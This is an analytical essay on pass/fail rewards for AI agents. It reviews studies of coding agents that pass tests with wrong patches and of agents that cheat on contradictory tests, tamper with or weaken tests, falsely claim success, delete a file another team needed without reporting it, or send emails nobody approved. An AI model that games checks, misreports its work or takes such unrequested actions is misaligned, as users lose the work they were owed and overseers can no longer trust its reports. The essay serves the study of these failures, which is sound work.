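*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example in which a model has five possible answers, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three pass the test. A pass/fail reward gives the top score of 1 to any model that sticks to those three, whether it always gives the first answer or uses a mixture. Only one mixture keeps the original odds between the passing answers. Its probabilities are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which we get by discarding the failing answers and rescaling the rest.

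This filtered model is the fully successful model closest to the original as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Its divergence from the original is about 0.69, compared with 2.30 for a model that always gives the first answer.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that with a pass/fail reward, a policy-gradient learner converges on the successful policy closest to its starting point, even without a penalty for moving away. This happens because the learner trains on its own samples, which are mostly answers that already have high probability. It shifts probability towards those that pass, so successful answers that were unlikely at the start get little reinforcement. The theorem assumes that the available policies form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also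 available.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea by using reinforcement learning to train a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success or failure. They compared the results with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers that someone else supplies. Both methods improved performance on the new task, but the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned models lost much more. These losses resemble the broken vase because the test for the new task does not cover the old abilities.

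In one experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, a small network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing. Whatever the training method, the amount of that skill it lost depended almost entirely on how far its answers about digits had moved from its original ones. The researchers could calculate which fully correct set of answers was closest to the original in this case, and a network trained to imitate that set forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore ended up fairly close to the original answers, but not as close as possible.

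Research on simpler learners points in a similar direction. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that an idealised version of one policy-gradient method converges to the optimal policy closest to its initial one, by a related measure. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) finds that another family of learners favours the most random optimal policies. The two tendencies coincide if the initial policy acts completely at random, because staying close to it then means staying as random as an optimal policy can be.

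Dymetman is less confident that large models behave this way. With the usual penalty of β times the divergence from the original model, the ideal solution approaches the filtered model as β shrinks. But a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, and then a small β means that a small gain in the pass rate can justify a large move away from the original model. With β at 0.01, for example, a gain of two percentage points justifies an increase of up to 2 in the divergence. The model may then move towards memorising a few answers, which is often the easiest way to pass every time.

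Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, which pass if the first symbol matches the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last. With β at 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97 per cent on just one of them. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the six passing sequences that contain two different symbols, which the trained model rarely produced. Limited memory does not fully account for the collapse, since Dymetman also saw it at low values of β in a model that could represent the filtered one exactly.

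The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem covers convex sets of policies, which neural networks generally do not form, and their experiments show that reinforcement learning changes the model less than imitation does. Neither point rules out a collapse onto a few answers. Dymetman cites several studies in which models trained on pass/fail rewards did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than before when allowed many attempts, sometimes fewer than the original model.

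The difference could be considerable for the parcel robot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot sometimes succeeds before training on "F delivered", and that 60 per cent of those successes follow Careful, 30 per cent Hasty and 10 per cent Wanderer. If training leads to the closest successful policy, the robot keeps these proportions and breaks a vase on three deliveries in ten. Its designer could reduce the breakages by starting with a more careful robot. If training collapses onto a single plan, the robot may follow Careful on every delivery or Hasty on every delivery, and its reward will be the same either way.

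## Evidence from agents judged by pass/fail tests

Software engineering tests Boolean specifications on a much larger scale than toy grids and three-symbol sequences. Programmers check a code change by running a test suite, a collection of small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Developers of AI coding agents use such suites to decide whether an agent has fixed a bug. The agent's patch (its change to the code) either passes all the required tests or fails. Every passing patch is a witness, so people can inspect these patches and count how many they would reject.

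### Why a bad patch can pass

There are several possible reasons why an agent would write a patch that passes the tests but that no engineer would want. The agent may have been able to write a proper fix easily but settled for the bad one because both pass, which is the indifference critics worry about. Or a proper fix may have been hard or impossible, so the bad patch was the surer way to pass. In that case the agent was responding to pressure to succeed. The agent may also have tried to fix the bug properly and made a mistake that the tests missed.

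An experimenter can separate these explanations by varying the difficulty of the honest solution while keeping the shortcut the same. In a hypothetical case, a shortcut passes 98 per cent of the time. If an honest fix passes equally often, pressure gives the agent no reason to prefer the shortcut, so any use of it suggests indifference. If an honest fix passes only 40 per cent of the time, an agent that maximizes its chance of passing takes the shortcut, so its choice is little evidence of what it would do in a tie. Mistakes would continue even if the experimenter removed the shortcut.

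### Repair programs that deleted the problem

Automated repair programs, which long predate language models, generate many small changes to faulty code and keep one that passes the tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of three such programs. Most of the patches did not pass the tests and had been accepted only because the software that ran the tests had errors. The overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to a single change that deleted functionality, which stops a crash if the deleted feature was causing it.

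*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes one test set-up in which the program under repair was an interpreter that also helped to evaluate its own tests. As with the cleaning robot's camera, the patch could change the measurement instead of the thing measured.

The review also covers work by Fan Long and Martin Rinard, who analysed all the patches that two later programs could generate. Wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the programs try more kinds of patch could even reduce the number of correct repairs, because a program that stops at the first passing patch became more likely to find a wrong one first. In another study in the review, researchers examined 1,988 passing patches from a repair program named PraPR and labelled 83 correct and 1,905 wrong, or about 23 wrong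 patches for each correct one.

These programs had no information about what the code was for, and their goal did not favour wrong patches over correct ones. They returned wrong patches because those were more numerous or came up sooner. This is good evidence of how an indifferent agent behaves when bad witnesses are common, but it does not isolate the effect of indifference, because correct patches were also much harder to find. Wu and colleagues note that, in another early study, novice programmers also wrote patches that passed the tests they had and failed others.

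### Passing patches that people would reject

The best-known benchmarks for coding agents are SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from 12 Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened by people for quality. The agent receives the report and the code and writes a patch. Tests taken largely from the developers' own fix determine whether the patch passes. The agent does not see the tests added with that fix, so it cannot easily tailor its patch to them.

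Several groups have examined the passing patches more closely. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran developers' tests that the benchmark leaves out and compared each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests, partly by creating wrong patches that still passed and adding tests to catch them. The evaluation group METR (2026), in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

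| Audit | Passing patches | Standard | Share that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 from three agents | All the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Developers' tests, comparison with their fix, and inspection of a sample | About 11% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 from 30 agents | Stricter tests | 19.8% |
| METR | 265 from five models | Would a maintainer accept it? | About half, after adjustment |

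The estimate of 11 per cent counts only clear errors. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, so the true share could be considerably higher.

One of the incorrect patches resembles the old deletions. Under one setting, a mathematics library rejected valid points because it wrongly concluded that their coordinates were imaginary numbers. The agent's patch switched off the check under that setting, so the library accepted the valid points but also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

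Other wrong patches look like ordinary oversights. In one task, the agent had to give a password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed even though they did not convert other kinds of password. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the patches their tests had rejected and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

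They suggest that training on test results encourages such shallow fixes. This is plausible, but the audit does not compare agents trained in different ways or measure how often human programmers make the same errors, so it does not establish the claim.

Maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written patches that the projects had actually adopted, so METR divides each model's score by 0.68. A model whose patches maintainers would accept on 34 per cent of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the bug or broke other code, while others were merely badly written. The models had no chance to respond to feedback, which human contributors usually have. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

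These audits give a good idea of how much a test suite leaves open, but little idea of why agents produce the patches they do. Most of the patches could be mistakes, since an agent that never saw the deciding tests may have believed its patch was correct.

A stricter specification can also exclude good solutions. Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required details specific to the developers' own fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, in which auditors revised 102 of 731 tasks. In 75 of those, the tests required details that the task had not specified. An agent may have no reliable honest way to pass such a test.

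### When passing honestly is hard or impossible

Agents often see some of the tests and revise their work until it passes. Wu and colleagues report an experiment on 449 tasks in which language models did this with automatically generated tests, while the experimenters kept other tests hidden.

| Model | Patches passing the visible tests, before and after revision | Of those, patches failing the hidden tests |
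|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 → 251 | 50 → 64 |
| GPT-4o | 176 → 198 | 58 → 71 |

For each model, revision produced 22 more passes. It also produced 14 more hidden failures for Claude and 13 more for GPT-4o. So about six in ten of the additional passes were hidden failures, compared with two or three in ten of the original ones. These are net changes, and some patches may have moved in the other direction. The additional passes came from tasks on which the first attempt had failed. Pressure would produce this higher failure rate, but those tasks were probably also harder, and harder tasks lead to more mistakes.

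In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests to contradict the written task, for example by altering an expected answer from 2 to 3, so that no honest solution could pass. They told the models to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so any pass was a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54 per cent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On shorter programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9 per cent.

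An honest agent cannot pass any of these tasks, so the experiment measures how strongly models pursue a pass against their instructions. It provides no evidence about what they would do if an honest solution were just as easy. A low pass rate is also ambiguous, because a model may have tried to pass and found no way to do it.

When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for a human to intervene, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. This option adds a third outcome to passing and failing, and the OpenAI models seem to have done much of their cheating because they lacked it. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent. Instructions that asked only for a correct function,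 without mentioning that it had to pass the tests, still left the rate above 85.

Allowing several attempts raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. It also raised the pass rate on the unaltered tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, so a designer who limits attempts to discourage cheating gives up some real successes.

Agents can also pass by writing weak tests of their own. In *TensorBench* (2026), agents extend a software framework and add tests for the new code, and no independent hidden tests check the result. An audit of 1,393 runs found weakened tests, patches with no real content, and some added tests that would pass whatever the code did. Tests that always pass are a clear case of vacuous satisfaction. *TensorBench* treats the pass rates of Qwen3 (22.1 per cent) and Gemini 3.1 (31.7 per cent) in particular as loose upper limits on the work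 completed. Rates that low suggest that both models found the honest work difficult, so pressure is the more likely explanation.

### Current models on ordinary tasks

Models differ widely in how often they cheat on the same checks. The security company Gray Swan has tested 20 models in 25 scenarios built around tasks it describes as ordinary, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated. In results available in early December 2026, the rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs.

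The highest of these rates is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a pass/fail check does not determine how often agents exploit it, and whatever the developers did in training matters a great deal. To attribute the cheating to indifference or pressure, we would also need to know how often each model could complete each scenario without cheating.

Faisal describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Deleting the file did free up space, so the agent completed the task while causing harm, as in the broken vase example. Its choice points to indifference if it could as easily have deleted something nobody needed, or to pressure if that was the only large file.

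Models may also cheat because they misunderstand what they are allowed to do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on computer-security tasks in which they must find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits, and it counts any shortcut outside those limits as cheating. Over 475 runs for each model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the limits.

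*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to separating the explanations because its experiment changed what agents had seen. Vaid told teams of agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. In a setting where agents rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

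Seeing the cheat made it easier to find and perhaps made it look permissible, but did not make the honest solution any harder. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. Imitation explains this better than pressure to pass, since an agent aiming only for acceptance would have looked for something else. These agents seem to have had no firm preference for honest work and to have used whatever solution was most readily available, much as the repair programs kept the first patch that passed.

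### Unrequested side effects

Agents that use websites and send email can complete a task and do something unwanted along the way. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for such agents that gives a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent carried out each part. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page it has no password for gets full marks for its work, although the task has failed.

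The checker writes its criteria before it looks at the run, and no such list covers everything that could go wrong. A separate step therefore searches the run for unrequested actions with real consequences, such as buying a warranty along with the product. Such an action almost always changes the yes-or-no result to a fail, but only partly reduces the graded score.

This partly answers the objection that designers would have to list in advance everything the agent must not damage. The specification can forbid unrequested damage in general and leave a judge to recognise it afterwards. That requires a reliable judge. Rosset and colleagues report that one earlier checker accepted at least 45 per cent of failed runs as successes, and another at least 22 per cent. Their own checker accepts between 1 and 8 per cent. An agent trained with one of the earlier checkers would receive full reward for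 many failures.

Side effects on easy tasks are the most direct evidence of indifference, because an agent that can succeed without them has little reason to cause them. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) gave assistants simulated errands with deliberately easy goals. Each errand contained a trap, such as a draft email the user had mentioned but not approved for sending. The assistant could avoid the trap by asking the user. The researchers recorded whether the assistant achieved the goal and whether it did anything the user had not agreed to, which they call a violation.

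| Assistant | Goal achieved | Goal achieved without a violation | Successes that included a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 77% | 48% | about 38% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 66% | about 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 56% | about 23% |
| Fo | 88% | 85% | about 3% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For GLM 5.3 Flash, 77 − 48 = 29, which is about 38 per cent of 77. A checker that tested only the goal would have counted all these runs as equal successes.

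Fo is a product of Wajo AI, the company that ran the tests. It surrounds a language model with extra instructions, tools and checks. Fo achieved the goal more often than the three plain models and committed fewer violations, so greater success did not require more violations. With the checks on, the model inside Fo still tried to send much the same unrequested emails, including one to a landlord the user had only been complaining about, but the checks held them back until the user had answered.

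These figures probably exaggerate the harm. When Olieslagers and colleagues read every violation their graders had flagged, they found clear harm in 19, 9 and 16 per cent of runs for the three plain models, and in none for Fo. The other cases were debatable or came from errors in the grading or the simulation. The traps also used wording that encouraged action, so some assistants may have misread what the user wanted. Even so, it is hard to blame pressure for clear harm in about one run in ten or more when the tasks had easy goals.

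Users' complaints follow a similar pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, placing 43.4 per cent under overeagerness and 1.2 per cent under tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and users notice an unwanted email more readily than an altered test.

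### Pass/fail and graded rewards on the same tasks

None of these studies trains the same model on the same tasks once with a pass/fail reward and once with a graded one, so none isolates the effect of a Boolean goal. Rosset and colleagues produce both kinds of score, but scoring finished runs does not show how an agent trained on those scores would behave. Fu and colleagues compared capped and uncapped rewards for language models, but their rewards came from a model of people's preferences, and the study had no honest passes to compare with shortcuts.

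Such a comparison might show that grading by the share of tests passed removes most of the incentive to cheat. Suppose a suite has ten tests and one requires a wrong answer, so an honest program passes nine. Under a pass/fail reward, the honest program scores 0 and a cheat scores 1, so a penalty for cheating has to exceed 1 to make honesty the better choice. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the honest program scores 0.9, and any penalty above 0.1 is enough. Without a penalty, the cheat still scores higher.

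If all ten tests are correct and an honest program can easily pass them, the honest program and the cheat both score 1 under either reward, so grading makes no difference. Grading would help only if it measured something the tests leave out, such as whether the program also works on other inputs.

An experiment could therefore train four copies of a model, one for each combination of task (easy or hard to solve honestly) and reward (pass/fail or graded). It would need a dependable way to recognise cheating. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the difference between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests, but an honest mistake can widen that gap as much as cheating does. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in ordinary computing tasks so that a program can detect their use. If the pressure explanation is right, cheating should be most common with a hard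 task and a pass/fail reward, and grading should reduce it. If agents are indifferent, some should take the shortcut even when the task is easy, at about the same rate under both rewards.

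## What the agent may do once the task is finished

A coding agent's run usually ends when it hands in its patch, but a robot is still switched on after it delivers its parcel, and "F delivered" doesn't restrict what it does next. The parcel robot's Careful and Wanderer plans differ in what the robot does after the delivery. Under Careful it parks, while under Wanderer it roams the building and blocks a fire door.

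### After a good prefix

The automaton for "F delivered" has two states, Waiting and Done. It starts in Waiting and reads the labels one step at a time.

| Present state | If "delivered" is false | If "delivered" is true |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | stays in Waiting | moves to Done |
| Done | stays in Done | stays in Done |

A run satisfies the formula if the automaton reaches Done. After that, the satisfaction probability is 1 whatever the robot does, because no action can take the automaton out of Done. Suppose Careful and Wanderer act identically until the delivery. They then reach Done at the same step and with the same probability, 0.97, so neither a probability maximizer nor a threshold satisficer has a reason to prefer one plan over the other. The robot could even take the parcel back, because "delivered" only has to be true once.

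The standard planning algorithm for such tasks, described in *LTLf synthesis under environment specifications for reachability and safety properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025), works backwards from the goal states. It finds the states from which one action is sure to reach the goal, then the states from which one action is sure to reach those, and so on. For each state it finds, it records an action that makes progress. In the goal states, no progress is left to make, so the algorithm allows any action. It also allows any action in states from which the agent can no longer guarantee success.

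### No reason to act, and no reason to refrain

Defenders of Boolean goals can point out that a finished agent has no reason to act. It also has no reason to resist shutdown or a new assignment, since neither can undo a good prefix.

Critics can reply that a finished agent has no reason to refrain from anything either. Blocking the fire door costs it nothing.

Both are right, because they are describing the same tie. The robot's behaviour depends on what breaks the tie. Even a slight penalty for using its battery will make it park, while a habit of moving left over from training will probably keep it moving.

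The defenders' version also assumes that the agent knows it has finished. The broomstick in the cauldron story was never quite certain, so it had a reason to keep pouring until its 1 pm deadline. But the deadline doesn't switch it off, so after 1 pm it is in the same position as the parcel robot, still running with a goal that no longer favours any action.

### Why training and testing can miss this

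Many training methods, including *LTL2Action*, end the episode as soon as the agent succeeds, so the learner gets no experience of what comes next. If it stores a separate estimate for each situation, its estimates for the time after delivery keep their initial values. A neural network chooses its actions after delivery by extrapolating from earlier situations, when moving was usually the right thing to do.

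Letting the episode continue after success gives the agent experience of that period. But every action in it earns the same reward, so this change alone doesn't make training favour parking.

Tests often have the same gap. In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), the software stopped the robot at the first step that met the goal. All 173 successful runs with a high-level agent ended this way. One composition test required the robot to store a block and leave the drawer open. In one run, the block was still falling at about 1.66 metres per second when the software recorded a success. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts a run as successful if the robot meets the goal at any step, even if it lifts an object briefly and then drops it. This is a fair test of a formula that begins with "eventually", but it doesn't show how the robot behaves when nobody stops it.

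### Agents that carry on

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, measured how often agents keep going after reaching a goal. They put 20 models in simulated houses and gave each the same 1,000 tasks, such as finding an object, checking whether a microwave is open or opening a refrigerator. At each step the agent saw only a first-person picture, with no confirmation that its last action had worked. It had between 5 and 40 steps, depending on the task. To succeed, it had to reach the goal and then end the run with a correct report.

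In the paper's terms, an agent drifted if it reached the goal but used up its steps without reporting. The table gives results for six of the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely.

| Model | Runs in which it reached the goal | Of those, runs with no report | False claims of success in all 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 4 (0.7%) | 225 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 4 (1.4%) | 302 |
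| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 15 (6%) | 650 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking version | 307 | 21 (7%) | 260 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 166 (42%) | 153 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 201 (50%) | 49 |

InternVL3.5-38B drifted in half the runs in which it reached the goal, while Gemini 3.1 Pro drifted in fewer than one in a hundred. But a low rate doesn't always reflect good judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely drifted, yet it falsely claimed success in 650 runs, so it seems to have been quick to end runs whether or not it had finished.

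When models reported correctly, they did so an average of only one or two steps after reaching the goal. Most of those that did not report by then never did.

Trouble moving around does not explain the drift. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with signals that indicated when something blocked the agent's path or an object was out of reach. With these signals, InternVL3.5-38B ran into obstacles about 7 times per run instead of 12, but its share of runs without a report hardly changed. The prompt's warning against claiming success too readily does not explain the drift either. Without that warning, the same model failed to report in 68 per cent of all runs, compared with 66 per cent with it.

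The drift seems mainly to have wasted steps. Most of what InternVL3.5-38B did after reaching the goal was navigation. In most tasks, the software checked the goal in the final state, so the drift figures exclude runs in which the agent undid its work, for example by turning a lamp on and then off again. Those runs counted as failures to reach the goal. But Chen and colleagues did not look for other damage, so their results cannot rule it out.

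These agents were also not designed to be indifferent between stopping and continuing. They had to report to succeed, so carrying on was a mistake. The study is good evidence that some models don't stop by default, but weaker evidence about what an agent does when it is indifferent in this way.

*CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that with an experiment that trained a small model to control a simulated robot arm by writing code. A successful run earned a reward of 1 if the agent declared that it had finished and 0.25 if it didn't. A separate network, the critic, estimated the chance of completing the task, and training gave each turn credit for changing that estimate. Once the objects were in place, the estimate was close to 1 whatever the agent did, just as in the automaton's Done state, so the decision to stop earned no credit from the critic.

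Late in training, the agent still completed the task in about 65 per cent of runs, but the share of runs in which it both completed the task and declared that it had finished fell from about 60 to 44 per cent. In the runs that account for this drop, it kept measuring and re-examining scenes it had already solved until it ran out of turns.

The extra checking resembles the broomstick's extra buckets, but the agent checked far more than its doubt about success could justify. The penalty was 0.3 for a false declaration and 0.1 for running out of turns on an unsolved task. Ignoring some smaller penalties, declaring was better unless the agent put its chance of having failed above about 79 per cent. The overall reward favoured stopping, but the agent still drifted towards extra checking because so little of the training signal concerned whether to stop.

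Fan and colleagues had already added a small penalty for everything the agent did after succeeding. In an earlier run without the penalty, the share of attempts in which the agent succeeded but did not declare it rose to about 20 per cent. The penalty only partly fixed the problem, and they suggest training the critic to predict "succeeded and finished" instead.

Agents that work with software have the same difficulty. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) has a category for agents that keep reasoning or using tools after giving their final answer, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) has one for agents that don't recognise when to stop.

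### A robot that has to stop

A designer could require the agent to stop. In *Synthesis with Mandatory Stop Actions*, De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues add a "stop" action to the agent's options. They accept a strategy only if, however the environment behaves, the agent eventually takes this action and then takes no other. The formula for this requirement is "not stop U G stop". The agent must also have completed its task by the time it stops.

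This rules out a Wanderer that roams for ever, but not one that roams for an hour after the delivery and then stops in front of the fire door. De Giacomo and colleagues compute strategies that stop as soon as they can, but the requirement itself allows the delay.

Stopping promptly can be dangerous too. In the main example, a cleaning robot lives in a shelter on Mars with people and has the task "F free", which means getting out. The robot has to open the airlock to leave. If the airlock is open while a machine called the emergency core is off, the shelter runs out of air two steps later. The robot could open the airlock with the core off, leave and stop. There is still air when it leaves, so this plan would succeed completely under a ban on air loss that applied only until the robot was free. The air then runs out, and the robot can no longer prevent it.

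The shelter also switches the core on by itself from time to time. The robot cannot rely on this, because the rule guarantees only that it will keep happening, with no limit on how long the robot may have to wait.

De Giacomo and colleagues therefore give the robot a safety goal, "G not air_outage", that must hold for ever, including after the robot stops. Their preferred plan is to open the airlock, start the core and then leave. If their formulas are read literally, even this plan is too slow, because the airlock is open for one step before the core comes on, which is enough to cause an outage two steps later. Starting the core before opening the airlock avoids the outage, as long as the core stays on.

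To find safe plans in general, a program can first look for every state from which the environment, while obeying its own rules, could still break the safety goal after the agent stops. These are called "Non-stop" states. An agent that has stopped has no choices left, so the program can find them by model checking, which is easier than solving a game between two players. It then searches for a strategy that completes the task, keeps the safety goal along the way and does not end in a Non-stop state.

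In a simplified version of the shelter, the airlock and the core stay as the robot leaves them. Of the four combinations, only an open airlock with the core off is a Non-stop state. The robot must open the airlock to get out and has no action for closing it, so it can finish only with the core on.

Stopping is not enough to make the agent safe, because whatever it has already set in motion can continue. Armstrong's satisficer could press its button, send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then stop.

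### What each remedy costs

Designers have several ways to control what an agent does after it finishes its task. The table applies them to Wanderer and to the robot that leaves the airlock open with the core off.

| Remedy | Wanderer | The open airlock |
|---|---|---|
| End the episode at success | Prevents the roaming | Does not help |
| Require a stop | Prevents endless roaming | Does not help |
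| Add permanent safety clauses | Prevents only the harms listed, such as blocking the door | Helps if air is on the list |
| Require a stop in a safe state | Prevents endless roaming and the listed harms | Helps if air is on the list |
| Reward the ability to do future tasks | Discourages blocking the door if that makes a later task harder | Discourages it if a later task needs the air |

**Ending the episode** means that something outside the agent switches it off when it succeeds. That requires a reliable way to detect success. A detector that relied on the cleaning robot's camera would switch the robot off as soon as the camera pointed at the ceiling. The robot also stops wherever it is, perhaps in a doorway or with a block in mid-air. If the switch fails, nobody knows what the robot will do, because it has never run past that point.

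**A required stop** prevents the agent from waiting for help. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a shared kitchen in which somebody else is sure to wash the dishes eventually. The agent cannot plan to wait for this, because it must be certain to stop whatever the others do. The paper proves that any assumption that something will eventually happen becomes useless to the agent, which makes some tasks impossible. Planning becomes simpler in practice, although the worst-case time is still doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. A robot that has stopped for good also cannot move aside when people need to get past.

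**Permanent safety clauses** still constrain the agent after the task is finished. For a task like "F delivered and G not blocked", the method that Aminof and colleagues describe first finds all the states from which the agent can satisfy the safety clause forever, then plans the delivery without leaving them. After the delivery, the agent follows a strategy that keeps it in those states. It may still move around, as long as it does nothing the safety clause forbids.

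The bigger problem is that such a task is never finished. If visitors sometimes block the fire door, an agent that maximizes its probability of success has a reason to guard the door day and night, perhaps by locking the corridor again. The agent therefore still has an incentive to do more, which finishing the task was supposed to remove.

Random events make this worse. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody blocks the door, whatever the robot does. The chance that the door stays clear for a whole year is about 69 per cent, and the chance that it stays clear forever is zero. Every policy, including never delivering the parcel, then has a satisfaction probability of zero, so the objective ranks them all equally. Limiting the clause to a fixed period avoids this, but the robot is unconstrained again when the period ends.

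**A required safe final state** combines a stop with a check on what happens next, as in the Mars shelter. The check needs a model that covers the time after the agent has stopped, and it is only as reliable as that model. The requirement can also rule out every plan. If visitors could block the fire door after the robot has parked, and the safety goal is "G not blocked", the robot may not stop in any state. The designer would have to limit the goal to blockages that the robot causes.

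The stop is essential to this remedy. If a designer omitted it and wrote "F (delivered and parked)", the robot could drive off again one step after parking, because it would already have a good prefix.

### Rewarding the ability to do something else later

These formulas protect only what the designer has thought to mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, try to avoid having to list everything that needs protecting. They start from the idea that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do other things in the same place. For example, if the robot breaks a vase, it can no longer put flowers in it.

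They therefore add an extra reward for the state in which the agent leaves the world:

extra reward = β × the sum over future tasks i of F(i) × E[γ^N(i)]

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, N(i) is the number of steps the best policy would need to complete it, γ is the discount factor, and β sets how much future tasks count. These tasks are also Boolean, since each only requires the agent to reach a particular state.

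Suppose only one of ten equally likely future tasks uses the vase, and that task would take ten steps. With γ at 0.99, it contributes 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ × β, or about 0.09β, which the agent loses if it breaks the vase.

In its simple form, this reward has a bad side effect of its own. In one test world, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. No future task can involve the sushi once it has been eaten, so the agent takes it off the belt before the customer can eat it. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing. In a world without chance, if the agent would need n steps for a future task and the imaginary one would need m, the agent is rewarded as if it needed the larger number of steps. Under the default policy the customer eats the sushi, so the agent earns nothing by saving it.

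The experiments tested the idea in small grid worlds. In one, a vase stands on the shortest route, and in another, the agent must push a box aside and can get it stuck in a corner. Two puzzles contain several boxes that the agent can trap while collecting coins. The figures are averages per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
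| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting point protects the vase but not the boxes. The box and coin tasks all require some irreversible step, and after that step, further damage doesn't reduce the reward. The future-task reward is still lower when a box is stuck than when it has only been moved. However, exact calculation took too much computation for the largest puzzle, and an agent using a neural network instead still trapped about one box in three.

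The designer also has to choose β and the default policy. If β is too high, the agent neglects its current task, so Krakovna and colleagues used the highest value that still let it finish. If the default is to do nothing, it is not always obvious what that means for a machine that is already running. Their proof that the default policy removes the incentive to interfere covers only deterministic environments.

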